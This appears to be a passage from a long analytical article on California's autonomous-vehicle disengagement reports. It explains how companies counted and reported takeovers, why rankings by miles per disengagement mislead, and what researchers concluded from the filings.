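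Still, the crash figures show that the disengagement ranking was a poor guide to safety on the road. Cruise ranked second of the twelve companies by miles per disengagement but had 21 of the 27 crashes that companies reported in the state. It averaged one crash every 6,270 miles, while Waymo had four crashes, or one every 88,136 miles. San Francisco's traffic distorts this comparison too, since a car there has more chances to be hit. But Cruise had one crash for every five disengagements and Waymo one for about every 16, so readers could not convert disengagements into crashes at a fixed rate.

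### What the companies were testing

Bosch and Mercedes-Benz ranked in the bottom two by miles per disengagement. A Bosch spokesperson told Bigelow that the company's three cars in California were testing systems it had no near-term plans to release, and that its engineers concentrated on edge cases, the rare situations that systems handle worst. Bosch said its tests were not meant as an endurance run. Navigant Research, a consultancy that ranked companies on their prospects of bringing self-driving cars to market, nevertheless placed Bosch and Mercedes-Benz's parent company third that winter.

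Tesla's scores are even harder to interpret. It reported no disengagements for 2015 and 182 in 550 miles for 2016. Harris found that four cars had produced nearly all of them over one long weekend in October, possibly while Tesla was filming a promotional video. Bryant Walker-Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, told him that so many disengagements in so few miles suggested that engineers occasionally borrowed a local car to get data for a specific project.

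A company can change its score by choosing what to test, without changing its car or its counting rule. Suppose a team drives a familiar ten-mile loop 1,000 times and has two disengagements. Its score is 5,000 miles per disengagement. It then spends another 1,000 miles looking for difficult left turns across oncoming traffic, and its drivers have to step in 20 times. The team now has 22 disengagements in 11,000 miles, so its score has fallen to 500, even though the software is the same and the engineers know much more about its weaknesses.

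In the equation, a team changes *w* when it moves to harder streets, and raises *t* when it stays on the same streets but seeks out awkward moments or loads an early version of new software. The standard figures did not distinguish these choices from bad driving. Davies pointed out that the logs also did not show whether a car was following a map or exploring an area for the first time.

Companies wanted some of these disengagements. Waymo used each one to generate hundreds or sometimes thousands of variations in simulation, changing details such as the speed and position of nearby road users. A spokesperson told Bigelow that the company aimed to gather as much data as possible on public roads while operating safely. A company that cared most about its ranking would keep its risky tests out of California. Waymo drove nearly two million miles nationwide in 2017, mostly outside California,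 so the ranking covered less than a fifth of its testing. According to The Robot Report, Waymo said the California reports were no longer indicative of its whole program.

Simpson made a different complaint about Cruise's choice of San Francisco, saying the company was "putting more people at risk in their quest for profits." He may have been right that difficult tests belong somewhere with fewer pedestrians. Miles per disengagement can't help decide that, because dangerous tests and difficult but well-supervised ones both score badly.

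### When a large gap still carries information

Bigelow listed most of these problems and still concluded that the reports were perhaps the best evidence available. Arizona, Nevada and Michigan required nothing similar, and the federal government asked only for voluntary safety assessments. The blog post *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports* (2017) went further, describing Waymo's lead as extreme, at one or two orders of magnitude, and then listed reasons the numbers were hard to compare. These positions are compatible, because biased figures can still support a conclusion if the gap between them is larger than the biases could produce.

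Comparing two companies' disengagement rates requires enough disengagements from both to rule out luck. BMW reported one in 638 miles. If disengagements occur at random at a steady rate, that is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true average of anywhere from about 115 to about 25,000 miles per disengagement, so BMW's second place for 2016 was meaningless. Waymo's 124 disengagements give a fairly precise estimate of its own average, roughly 4,300 to 6,200 miles.

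The gap between two companies' scores also has to be too large for routes and counting rules to explain. In the invented example, the city rate is 20 times the freeway rate, so routes alone could make one company's score at most 20 times another's, if one drove only on freeways and the other only in the city. If the freeway company also reported only one takeover in 25, about the share that the anonymous account of Cruise implies, while the city company reported every one, its score could be 500 times higher with no difference in the cars. Waymo's score for 2016 was about 145 times Cruise's and 35 times Nissan's. Both gaps are below 500, though reaching that limit takes two extreme assumptions that favor the same company.

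The inference works only between companies that do the same kind of testing and whose drivers are about equally quick to take over. Waymo's lead over Bosch was more than 7,000-fold, far above the limit, but Bosch was looking for edge cases, and a team can provoke as many disengagements as it wants.

Waymo probably had the best software in 2016. It had driven 97 percent of the year's miles, and it said almost all its driving was on complex urban or suburban streets, so easy freeway driving probably doesn't explain its lead. But its 2017 lead over Cruise was only about 4.5-fold, and readers could not safely conclude anything from it.

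A company could also be ahead of its rivals without being ready to run cars without a human driver. Walker-Smith told Harris that he would want to know what Waymo's cars could do when they detected a fault themselves. A car that can pull over and stop safely may not need a driver for that disengagement, but a car that just gives up control does. The Robot Report needed this information to support its claim that Waymo was ready. Consumer Watchdog's more modest claim had better support, since the companies themselves were reporting that safety had sometimes required a human. But its figures could not show how often a car without a driver would have hurt anyone.

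The written descriptions of individual disengagements were more useful than the scores, at least after the DMV pressed companies for detail. In the spring of 2018 it asked eight companies to clarify their reports, and *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars' Shortcomings* (Edelstein, 2018) summarized the replies. Waymo said one of its cars had missed a sign forbidding right turns on red. Cruise described a car that had not braked hard enough for a stop sign and another that had planned a turn into a gap too small for it. Cruise's parent, GM, had originally reported that none of its disengagements resulted from a failure of the autonomous technology.

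## 2019 and 2020: companies change their counts and reject the figures

When the first figures for 2018 came out in February 2019, Apple seemed to have some of the worst self-driving cars in California. They averaged 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 1.1 miles. HotHardware's *Apple Places Dead Last In Autonomous Car Disengagements Reported To CA DMV* compared this with Waymo's 0.09 per 1,000 miles. The next day the DMV published Apple's cover letter, in which the company explained that it had changed how it counted disengagements in the middle of 2018.

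### Apple's two counts

Jamie Waydo, Apple's senior director of autonomous systems engineering, sent the letter on December 21, 2018, and AppleInsider quoted much of it. At first, Apple had counted every manual takeover and every software disengagement. Its test drivers had to take the wheel whenever the car met something beyond its proven abilities, such as an approaching emergency vehicle, a construction zone or an unexpected object in the road. They could also take over whenever they thought it necessary. A software disengagement happened when the system detected a problem in itself, such as losing track of an object or being unable to plan a path.

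From July 2018, Apple reported only what it called "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. The letter gave totals under each rule:

| Period | What Apple counted | Autonomous test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 to June 2018 | Every manual takeover (40,198) and software disengagement (36,359) | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.32 |
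| July to November 2018 | Important disengagements only | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 |

Apple's score rose more than 6,000-fold from the first period to the second, far more than driving software improves in a summer. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) pointed out that Apple would rank much better if other companies used similar thresholds.

The figure in the headlines, one disengagement every 1.1 miles, combines counts made under both rules. It covers the year to November 2018, when Apple drove 79,745 miles. About 70 percent of those miles came after the change and added only 28 disengagements, so the combined rate is well below the earlier rate of about three disengagements per mile.

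Apple's early count also distorted the figures for the whole state. AppleInsider reported that, in the preliminary data, all companies together had 73,550 disengagements in just over two million miles, or one every 27 miles. Judging by its rate, Apple had about 69,500 of them. Without Apple, the average was about one every 480 miles.

Apple had wanted a narrower definition from the start. In April 2017, the first month covered by its first report, Apple (2017) wrote to the DMV proposing that companies count only unexpected events or failures in which the driver had to take control to prevent a crash or a traffic violation. This would have excluded software faults that did not affect safety, takeovers that drivers were trained to make in places like construction zones, and "discretionary decisions", such as taking over because another vehicle seemed to be approaching too fast. Apple complained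 that companies were reporting inconsistently and that the resulting press coverage had confused the public. The DMV did not adopt the proposal, but the definition Apple used for its own count from July 2018 was nearly the same.

It is doubtful whether this count satisfied section 227.50. The regulation required companies to report a deactivation when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected", and did not require the failure to be dangerous. At least some of Apple's software disengagements must have met that description without qualifying as important. But Apple's earlier count probably included many takeovers that the regulation did not cover, such as planned ones at roadworks. A count that followed the regulation closely would have fallen between the two, and nobody outside Apple could work out where.

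Apple also asked the DMV in 2017 to drop a proposed requirement to describe what kind of incident would have happened without the disengagement, because this "requires speculation about future events that have not occurred." The final rule omitted the requirement. Apple's objection was reasonable, but it applies equally to Apple's own definition, since deciding whether a takeover prevented a crash requires speculating about what the car would have done.

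### Comparing a company with its own past

The Robot Report printed miles per disengagement for 2018 and 2019 side by side so that readers could compare each company with itself a year earlier, even if the companies could not be compared with each other. It warned that companies might have become more or less cautious between the two years and that it had no way of knowing.

This kind of comparison works only if the company keeps driving on similar roads and reporting the same share of its takeovers. Apple's figures show how badly it can fail. For 2019 the company reported 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles, or one every 118 miles. That is a hundredfold improvement on the 1.1 miles per disengagement published for 2018, but a 17-fold decline from the 2,005 miles Apple reported for the second half of that year. According to AppleInsider's *Apple greatly reduced autonomous vehicle testing in 2019*,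 Apple had probably changed its method again, which would make both comparisons worthless.

Journalists still compared the figures. 9to5Mac listed Apple's rates for 2018, 2019 and 2020 as a record of how its testing had progressed. Fortune (2021) took Apple's rise from 118 miles per disengagement in 2019 to 145 in 2020 as a sign that the technology had improved. But Apple had only 64 disengagements in 2019 and 130 in 2020, so chance alone could explain a difference of that size.

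Cruise's 2019 figures have a similar but milder problem. The company reported the two halves of the year separately because it had upgraded its cars and revamped its testing procedures, according to VentureBeat. Its average rose from 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half to 20,110 in the second. Better software and new procedures could each have contributed to the rise, and the totals don't separate their effects.

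Apple and Cruise announced their changes. If a company had begun to exclude more takeovers without saying so, readers would have seen the same jump in its score with no letter to explain it.

### Tesla's 12.2 miles

Tesla hardly appeared in the reports. Consumer Watchdog's *Robot Cars On Average Required A Human Takeover Every 14 Miles Driven* noted that Tesla told the DMV it tested on public roads around the world but reported no tests in California for 2018. For 2019, Tesla reported 12.2 miles and no disengagements. It drove all of those miles on one trip around its Palo Alto headquarters in April, according to Claims Journal. Tesla could not be ranked because miles per disengagement can't be calculated with zero disengagements.

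The company still collected data from public roads. It told the DMV that it tested its autonomous features in "shadow" mode, by collecting anonymized data from more than 400,000 customers' cars during ordinary driving. It did not have to report any of this because the customers were using driver assistance, which the testing rules did not cover.

This exemption is a problem because a human supervises nearly every test of a self-driving car, just as one supervises driver assistance. Apple warned the DMV about this overlap in its 2017 letter. It wrote that a system that a safety driver supervises is Level 2 under the SAE definitions, so a company might argue that it needed no permit to develop a Level 4 car as long as somebody was watching the road. Apple asked the DMV to delete or clarify the wording.

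According to Brad Templeton (2022), in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, Uber had tried this argument and the DMV forced it to give way, on the ground that what mattered was the kind of system a company was trying to build. Tesla sold a product called "Full Self Driving Beta" but described it to the government as driver assistance. Templeton, who wrote about self-driving cars for Forbes and had the Tesla product on his own car, guessed that its miles per intervention would be among the poorer scores, but he could not tell which of the customers' interventions were necessary.

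The exemption for driver assistance remained in place until the DMV dropped the disengagement reports in April 2026. While Tesla's system counted as driver assistance, the miles its customers drove with it in California did not count toward the reports.

### The results published in February 2020

The DMV published the reports for the year to November 2019 on February 26, 2020. Companies had driven about 2.88 million autonomous miles, and Waymo and Cruise accounted for 79 percent of them. These are some of the results, mostly from The Robot Report's tables:

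| Company | Autonomous test miles | Reported disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 0.055 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1,454,137 | 110 | 0.076 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 0.082 | 12,221 |
| AutoX | 32,054 | 3 | 0.094 | 10,685 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 0.15 | 6,476 |
| Apple | 7,544 | 64 | 8.5 | 118 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 10.6 | 95 |
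| Toyota Research Institute | 1,817 | 2,947 | 1,622 | 0.6 |

(The Robot Report gave Aurora 141 disengagements. VentureBeat's figure of 142 matches the rate that Aurora published.)

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had averaged only 206 miles per disengagement the year before, so its score had risen 88-fold. It reported only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, and three more would have dropped it from first place to third, behind Waymo and Cruise. If disengagements happen at random at a steady rate, that record is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true average of about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. The scores of the next three companies fall within that range. Baidu also ran just four cars in California and did most of its testing in China.

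Aurora, a start-up that Chris Urmson co-founded after running Google's program, had a disengagement rate about 140 times Waymo's, but its explanation makes the gap less alarming. According to VentureBeat, Aurora attributed a quarter of its disengagements to one software problem that it fixed early in the year. It had also moved to harder streets. According to *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (Urmson, 2020), in a typical mile Aurora's cars met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians as in 2018. The rate barely changed, from 11.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles to 10.6, which Urmson said was by design.

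### What Waymo, Cruise and Aurora objected to

Waymo responded on the day of publication with seven tweets, which The Robot Report reprinted. It wrote that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do and should not be used to compare companies or judge whether a car was ready. Waymo explained that it did most of its large-scale driving in Phoenix, where passengers rode in cars with finished software releases. In California its engineers were mainly developing the next generation of the system, so the reports covered software that passengers were not using. Waymo also expected its rate to rise and fall with the timing of releases, which it said "invalidates time-series comparisons."

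Only a year earlier, Waymo had announced that its rate had halved and that this showed its cars were "getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations. The reversal looks opportunistic, particularly as Baidu had just taken first place, but Waymo was not explaining away a bad year, since its own score had improved again in 2019. In the 2019 post, Waymo had also said that its cars would have more disengagements as they entered new territory or learned new skills, and that these were a good thing. As predicted, its score fell sharply in 2021, while it was moving to a new vehicle and, Templeton thought, shifting its tests from Silicon Valley to San Francisco.

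Kyle Vogt, by then Cruise's chief technology officer, had published an essay against the metric in January 2020. He called it a myth that disengagements meaningfully signal whether a car is ready for commercial use. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, the essay said that Cruise's test drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users, or reacted to something the car could have handled. Vogt compared this to sitting in the back of someone else's car and wanting to grab the wheel. GM Authority (2020) quoted his claim that in complex enough surroundings, even a well-trained and attentive person finds it nearly impossible to avoid touching the wheel.

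Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, a city complex enough for Vogt's argument to apply. In February 2021, as The Robot Report noted, Cruise advertised that it had averaged one "reportable disengagement" every 28,520 miles in 2020 and had none in the last three months of the year. If Vogt was right about human drivers, Cruise's drivers must have touched the wheel many times in those three months, and Cruise must have judged that none of these takeovers had to be reported. Cruise was therefore promoting a figure that depended heavily on its own judgment, a year after Vogt had told readers not to rely on such figures.

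Aurora's Urmson wrote in *Defining Progress in 2020* that disengagement rates meant little because the industry had no clear definition of a disengagement and because companies kept adding abilities and moving to harder places. Aurora called its own disengagements "reactionary" when the driver thought something unsafe might occur or disliked how the car was driving. It called them "policy" disengagements when the driver took over in advance because engineers had not yet taught the car to handle the situation. For example, Aurora's drivers took over before every left turn across oncoming traffic until the car could make these turns.

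The distinction is useful because a fall in each kind means something different. Fewer policy disengagements mean that Aurora trusts the car with more of the driving. Reactionary disengagements may rise at the same time, because the car is now attempting turns that a human used to make. The state's total would combine the two, so it could stay flat while the car improved a great deal, as may have happened to Aurora in 2019.

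Urmson preferred to measure progress by improvements in the core technology, and estimated that engineers could learn as much from one simulated mile as from 1,000 on the road. Sixteen months earlier, he had put more weight on real driving. In *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress* (2018), he called miles driven "probably the most useful metric", though he said engineers learned less from easy freeway miles. Aurora drove few autonomous miles in 2019 and had invested heavily in simulation, so the new measure favored the company. But Urmson's objection to disengagement rates does not depend on that measure, and he had been warning against simple readings of them since Google's first report.

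### How a published count could change the testing

The companies' most serious charge was that rankings could make testing more dangerous. The argument builds on Google's warning in 2014 that test drivers would hesitate to take over:

1. The DMV publishes each company's disengagements, and journalists and investors treat a low count as a sign of a good car.
2. A test driver who takes over early may add one to the count, even if the car would have coped. A driver who waits adds nothing unless the car really fails.
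3. The company therefore gains if its drivers wait longer, although waiting leaves them less time to prevent a crash.
4. It also gains if it drives easy roads, where there is less to go wrong.
5. It can move its difficult tests to another state or into a simulator, where disengagements don't count.

An invented example shows how large an effect the second and third steps could have. Suppose a company's cars drive 100,000 miles and get into 200 doubtful situations, 190 of which they would handle correctly. Cautious drivers take over all 200 times, and nobody gets hurt. If the company reports every takeover, it scores 500 miles per disengagement. Less cautious drivers wait until they are sure the car is failing, so they take over only ten times, once too late to avoid a crash. The company then scores 10,000 miles per disengagement, which is 20 times better, despite a crash that the cautious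 drivers would have prevented.

Urmson told Claims Journal that measuring a company by its disengagement rate created an "odd incentive" because drivers would feel the pressure. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had explained Tesla's 2016 figures, said in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports* that to look good he would drive "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do his real testing elsewhere.

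These arguments are about what companies could gain, and there is much less evidence that companies acted on those incentives. Neither Urmson nor Templeton named a driver who had avoided taking over to protect a score. Apple ordered its drivers to take over early and reported tens of thousands of takeovers as a result. Companies that replayed takeovers in simulation and left the harmless ones out of their counts removed most of the penalty for caution, but the engineers who decided which ones were harmless then had a reason to keep the count low.

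The evidence that companies chose easy roads is mostly accusation. Vogt wrote that companies limited disengagements on demonstration routes by avoiding areas with cyclists and pedestrians, but as quoted he did not name the companies, and a demonstration for guests differs from a year of testing. The law firm Fenwick (2020) reported that some in the industry accused competitors of choosing easier routes over time to appear to be improving. Cruise and Aurora, whose executives complained most strongly, tested on difficult streets.

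Claims Journal wrote that Arizona and Florida had become centers for testing partly because they had no disclosure requirements. That may be true, but disclosure covers more than disengagements, and Waymo had a taxi service to run in Phoenix. Waymo's division of work is also hard to reconcile with Smith's prediction. A company trying to protect its California score would develop new software elsewhere and bring only the finished version to California, but Waymo said it was doing nearly the reverse.

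Aurora said it preferred simulation because road testing was "slow, expensive and inefficient." Fenwick argued that the reports discouraged simulation, because a company with few road miles would look unready. The reports could also encourage it, since the DMV published both total miles and miles per disengagement. Moving hard tests into a simulator reduces a company's total miles but improves its miles per disengagement.

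The best-documented response to the rankings is a change in counting, which required no change in driving. In 2017 Apple complained about press coverage of the counts, and in 2018 it adopted a narrower definition for its own count. Even this does not prove that the rankings caused the change, because Apple had also argued for the narrower definition on its merits.

### Measuring the safety of the tests instead

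Templeton (2019), in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, argued that the state was measuring the wrong thing because the public has an interest in whether the tests are safe, not in how good the prototypes are. He wanted regulators to look at the safety record of the car and driver together. In a reply to a reader, he suggested making a company pay two or three times the usual cost of a crash in the early years, to give it a strong reason to avoid one.

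This would reverse the incentive for test drivers, because an early takeover could only improve the company's record. The state would also need little new paperwork, because companies already had to report, within ten days, any collision that caused damage, injury or death.

Still, crashes are a coarse measure. Fenwick had counted 24 collision reports in 2020 by the time it wrote, and in nearly all of them another driver had hit the test car from behind. A crash rate also depends on the roads a company chooses, much as a disengagement rate does. And a good record with test drivers doesn't show how the cars would perform without them. The DMV could use Templeton's proposal to decide whether a company should go on testing with a driver, but not whether it should be allowed to remove the driver, which is the question many readers of the rankings wanted to answer.

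### The case for keeping the reports and fixing the definition

The companies making these objections also had reasons to want less disclosure. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specializing in autonomous transportation, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. Fenwick noted that in the filings, the Toyota Research Institute described almost all of its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", and several companies wrote "perception discrepancy", which could mean anything from a precaution to a very dangerous failure. Companies that filled in the form this way were partly responsible for the missing context.

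The reports also had few alternatives. Piekniewski (2020), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2020 update*, considered the numbers essentially flawed and easy to game, but plotted them every year because they were "the only official numbers we get." Vogt himself wrote that they were good for giving the public a sense of what was happening on the roads. He promised a proper statistical comparison of Cruise's cars with human drivers in the same surroundings, but only once the cars were ready for deployment. Waymo promised to share its safety framework later in 2020. Embark, a self-driving truck company, had voluntarily published a disengagement report for 2018 but declined to publish another. Companies can stop voluntary reporting whenever they like, which is a good argument for a legal requirement, even an imperfect one.

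Some critics wanted to keep the reports but define disengagements better. Pete Kelly, managing director of the research firm LMC Automotive, told Claims Journal that the problem "comes down to standardization." He wanted policymakers to specify when a test driver should take over and to require fuller descriptions of what the car did. Dmitry Polishchuk, who ran the self-driving project at the Russian company Yandex, told VentureBeat that Yandex had published no disengagement report because it was waiting for an industry standard.

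In 2022, Templeton sketched what a standard might contain. He would have sorted disengagements by what a simulation showed would have happened if the driver had not intervened. The outcomes ranged from collisions, graded by severity, to traffic violations without contact, to needless worry by the driver. He had separate categories for software faults, for cars that were too cautious and blocked traffic, and for drivers who were only taking a break. Under such a scheme, Apple's 76,557 early disengagements would have fallen into several groups, and its rule change in July 2018 would not have removed most of them from the count.

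A standard definition of a disengagement would mainly have fixed the counting. Companies would still have driven on different roads, so the DMV would also have needed their miles by type of road. The companies would also still have tested for different purposes, which no definition can correct for.

Even to settle how disengagements should be counted, the DMV would have had to choose between a count of every takeover, which is easy to check but penalizes cautious drivers, and a narrower count that depends on judgment. Templeton doubted that companies would all measure the same way without audits. Requiring both totals would have let readers see whether a company's disengagements fell because its drivers took over less often or because its engineers excused more of the takeovers. It would also have made a sudden change like Apple's obvious from the figures alone.

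## 2016 to 2026: what researchers found in the filings

While companies argued over what their counts meant, engineers and statisticians, who had little else to work with, studied the filings for evidence about the cars. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) said in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* that they knew of no other public data on the failures of self-driving cars.

The filings were hard to analyze. Before 2017 the DMV had no uniform format, so each company used its own layout, and many filings arrived as scanned images. Banerjee and colleagues ran the scans through character-recognition software and manually converted the pages it could not read. In one Volkswagen entry, a driver supposedly took nearly four hours to respond to a warning. Even the mileage in the first filings is uncertain. Consumer Watchdog put it at 523,958 miles, but Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in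 *Autonomous Vehicles*, put it at 460,097.

### How quickly test drivers took over

The early filings had to include how long each test driver took to assume control after the car warned of a failure. Dixit and colleagues analyzed these times for September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave usable figures, because the other companies that reported times gave only upper limits, such as less than one second. Google's drivers averaged 0.83 seconds over 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's averaged 0.84 seconds over 487. A car going 25 miles per hour covers about nine meters in that time.

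Banerjee and colleagues added another year of filings and got an average reaction time of 0.85 seconds. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) extended the analysis through 2017, after which the filings no longer included these times. Averages like these fall between typical braking times for motorcyclists (0.60 seconds) and car drivers (1.13 seconds), according to the research review in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021).

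The comparison with braking favors the cars. The DMV counted reaction time from when the car alerted the driver, so it left out the time the car needed to detect its own fault. This method also could not time takeovers in which the driver saw a danger the car had missed. And companies trained and paid these drivers to watch the road. The times suggest that professionals respond quickly to an alarm, but they don't show how quickly drivers respond to failures without one, or how quickly ordinary owners would respond.

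Dixit and colleagues also used the filings to study trust. They found that drivers' reaction times rose slightly as a company's cars accumulated miles, with a correlation of 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google. They took this as a sign that drivers had come to trust the cars and were less ready to intervene. Banerjee and colleagues found similar correlations, 0.11 and 0.19. The effect is probably real but small, since a correlation of 0.16 means accumulated miles account for less than 3 percent of the variation in reaction times.

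The second piece of evidence was that drivers took over more often in months when the cars disengaged by themselves more often. The correlation between the two monthly rates was 0.73, which Dixit and colleagues attributed mainly to trust. They thought a driver who has seen the car disengage several times becomes quicker to take the wheel. But a faulty software release or a month on harder streets would also raise both rates. The figures came from only two companies, Mercedes-Benz, with about 980 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and Google, with 1.1. If Dixit and colleagues pooled the two, as they appear to have done, much of the correlation may reflect Mercedes-Benz's far higher rates of both kinds of disengagement.

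Neither group asked any drivers whether they trusted the cars, and the filings contain only the drivers' actions. Trust is a plausible explanation for those actions, and Zhang (2021) also describes drivers who take over because they feel uncomfortable with the system or don't trust it. But there are other possible explanations.

### Estimating a rate that changes over time

A yearly average doesn't show changes within the year. From December 2017, the filings gave the exact date of every disengagement instead of monthly totals. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) used these dates in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* to estimate how four companies' disengagement rates changed over the two years to November 2019. Their method comes from software reliability, where engineers use it to track how often a program fails as programmers fix its bugs.

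The model starts from a simple product:

expected disengagements for one car on one day = the company's rate on that date × thousands of miles the car drove that day

If a car drives 100 miles a day and the rate is 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles, the expected number in a 30-day month is 0.6. If the rate then halves and the car drives twice as far, the expected monthly count is still 0.6, so a reader who looked only at the counts would miss the improvement.

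The miles are known, at least roughly, and the rate is the unknown. Hong and colleagues estimated it in these steps:

1. They divided each car's monthly miles by the number of days in the month, because the filings did not give daily miles.
2. They chose a type of curve for the rate. Some of their curves followed a standard formula with two or three adjustable numbers. Another, called a spline, joined several short curves and could bend more freely.
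3. For each possible curve, they calculated how probable the company's actual record would be. A curve scores well if it is high on dates when disengagements happened and low during long stretches of driving without any.
4. They kept the curve that made the actual record most probable.
5. They repeated the fit many times, giving individual cars more or less weight at random, to find out how much the result depended on a few cars.

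The rate in this model depends on the date. It does not depend directly on how many miles the company has accumulated, which only determine how many chances the cars had to disengage. The results were:

| Company | Autonomous test miles | Disengagements | Average per 1,000 miles | Estimated rate at the start | Estimated rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710,136 | 224 | 0.083 | about 0.1 | about 0.05 |
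| Cruise | 1,278,661 | 154 | 0.120 | about 0.2 | about 0.05 |
| Pony.ai | 190,871 | 43 | 0.225 | about 10 | about 0.1 |
| Zoox | 97,780 | 58 | 0.593 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

Pony.ai's hundredfold improvement is the least certain of these results. All its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that each drove about ten miles a day. A few disengagements over so few miles produce a very high starting rate and wide uncertainty around the curve.

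Hong and colleagues wrote that a decreasing trend "means an improvement in AI technology." For that to be true, the company's reporting standard, its drivers' readiness to take over and the difficulty of its roads and tests must all have stayed the same. Their model is also valid only if one disengagement doesn't make another more likely, which isn't the case if the same bug causes five disengagements in an afternoon.

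The researchers could check only some of their assumptions. After adjusting for mileage, they found no sign that some of a company's cars had more disengagements than others. But they acknowledged that they had no data on speed, type of street or vehicle model. Cruise, for example, had changed its testing procedures in mid-2019, so its curve is a better guide to its reported disengagement rate than to the software's performance.

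### Four explanations for a falling rate

More recent research has the same difficulty. In *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?*, Skokan and Mareček (2025) found that reported disengagements declined even as companies drove farther. But the companies collected data differently, drove in different conditions and reported inconsistently, so Skokan and Mareček concluded only that the technology had possibly improved. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, by Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), examined the trends and causes in the filings for 2019 to 2022 and still described disengagements as "crucial indicators."

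Suppose a company's reported rate halves in a year. Any of these changes could be the reason:

| What changed | Why the reported rate fell | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The software | The car copes with situations in which it used to need help | A replay of the old takeovers with the new software |
| The drivers | They trust the car more and wait longer before intervening | Later takeovers and more near misses |
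| The threshold | The car tolerates a fault that used to trigger a handover, or engineers excuse more takeovers | A record of each change, and a count of all takeovers |
| The roads | The cars meet fewer difficult situations | Miles by type of road and traffic |

The filings contained none of the evidence in the last column. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warned about two of the explanations, the drivers and the threshold. It noted that a rate may fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system has not changed. These two explanations are also the most worrying, because the score improves while the protection gets weaker.

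Separating the disengagements started by the car from those started by the driver helps a little. *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, from the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA, describes research on the filings from 2014 to 2019. Disengagements started by the car became less frequent, while those started by the driver became slightly more frequent and made up more than 80 percent of the total. DEKRA's Thomas Wagner suggested that drivers' confidence might have stagnated or declined, or that drivers might have learned the system's limits with experience.

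This is hard to reconcile with the simple account of trust from 2016. If drivers take over more because they have seen the car disengage on its own, they should take over less as that happens less often. The companies in the data may have changed, or their cars may have moved to harder streets where drivers had more reason to intervene. A rise in drivers' takeovers is as ambiguous as a fall in total disengagements.

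### What the written causes revealed

Each filing also described the facts behind every disengagement, and some descriptions are informative. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* collected examples from several companies. Phantom AI's cars had trouble perceiving traffic lights, Mercedes-Benz reported sun glare, WeRide reported small debris in the road, and Nullmax wrote simply "too big rain." An engineer or regulator could follow up on any of these by asking whether the company had fixed the fault and how it had tested the repair.

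Counting the causes is much harder because the DMV gave companies no list of causes to choose from, so every group of researchers had to invent its own. Banerjee and colleagues built a dictionary of phrases from the filings for September 2014 to November 2016, which covered 5,328 disengagements by 144 cars. A program then gave each entry the label whose keywords it matched most. For example, it labeled a Nissan entry about a frozen software module as a computing fault, and one about a car that didn't see the vehicle ahead as a perception fault.

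Banerjee and colleagues' main finding was that machine learning caused 64 percent of all disengagements, with about 44 percent coming from perception and 20 percent from planning and control. Most of the rest came from ordinary hardware and software faults. But these percentages seem to describe only about a quarter of the data. The researchers published a breakdown for Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo. They also published one for Tesla, whose causes were nearly all unknown, but set it aside. Weighting the first four companies' figures by their disengagements gives about 43 percent for perception and 22 percent for planning and control, almost the same as the overall result. Those four companies had 1,431 of the 5,328 disengagements. The breakdown leaves out Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and Cruise, which had 3,711.

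The share of disengagements attributed to each cause also depends on how a study defines its categories. Waymo often gave the cause as "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user." Banerjee and colleagues counted this as a machine-learning fault, because the car has to interpret what is happening around it. Song and colleagues put reckless road users in a separate category from faults in the vehicle. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness* classified 61 of Waymo's 110 disengagements in 2019 as perception problems, including wrong predictions of what other road users would do. Banerjee and colleagues treated a failure to anticipate another driver as a planning problem. Each choice is reasonable, but a reader who compared percentages from different studies could mistake a difference in classification for a change in the cars.

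*Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) used a far larger sample of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, according to *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*. Song and colleagues report the study's breakdown of causes as 35 percent planning, 26 percent hardware and software, 21 percent perception and 7 percent control.

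The large sample is less reassuring than it looks because around 95 percent of it must come from a single year's filings. Companies had reported only about 7,600 disengagements up to November 2017. In the next year's filings, Apple reported nearly every takeover and software fault, about 69,500 in total. Unless Boggs and colleagues gave Apple's entries less weight, Apple's counting rule strongly influenced a result that appears to describe the whole industry.

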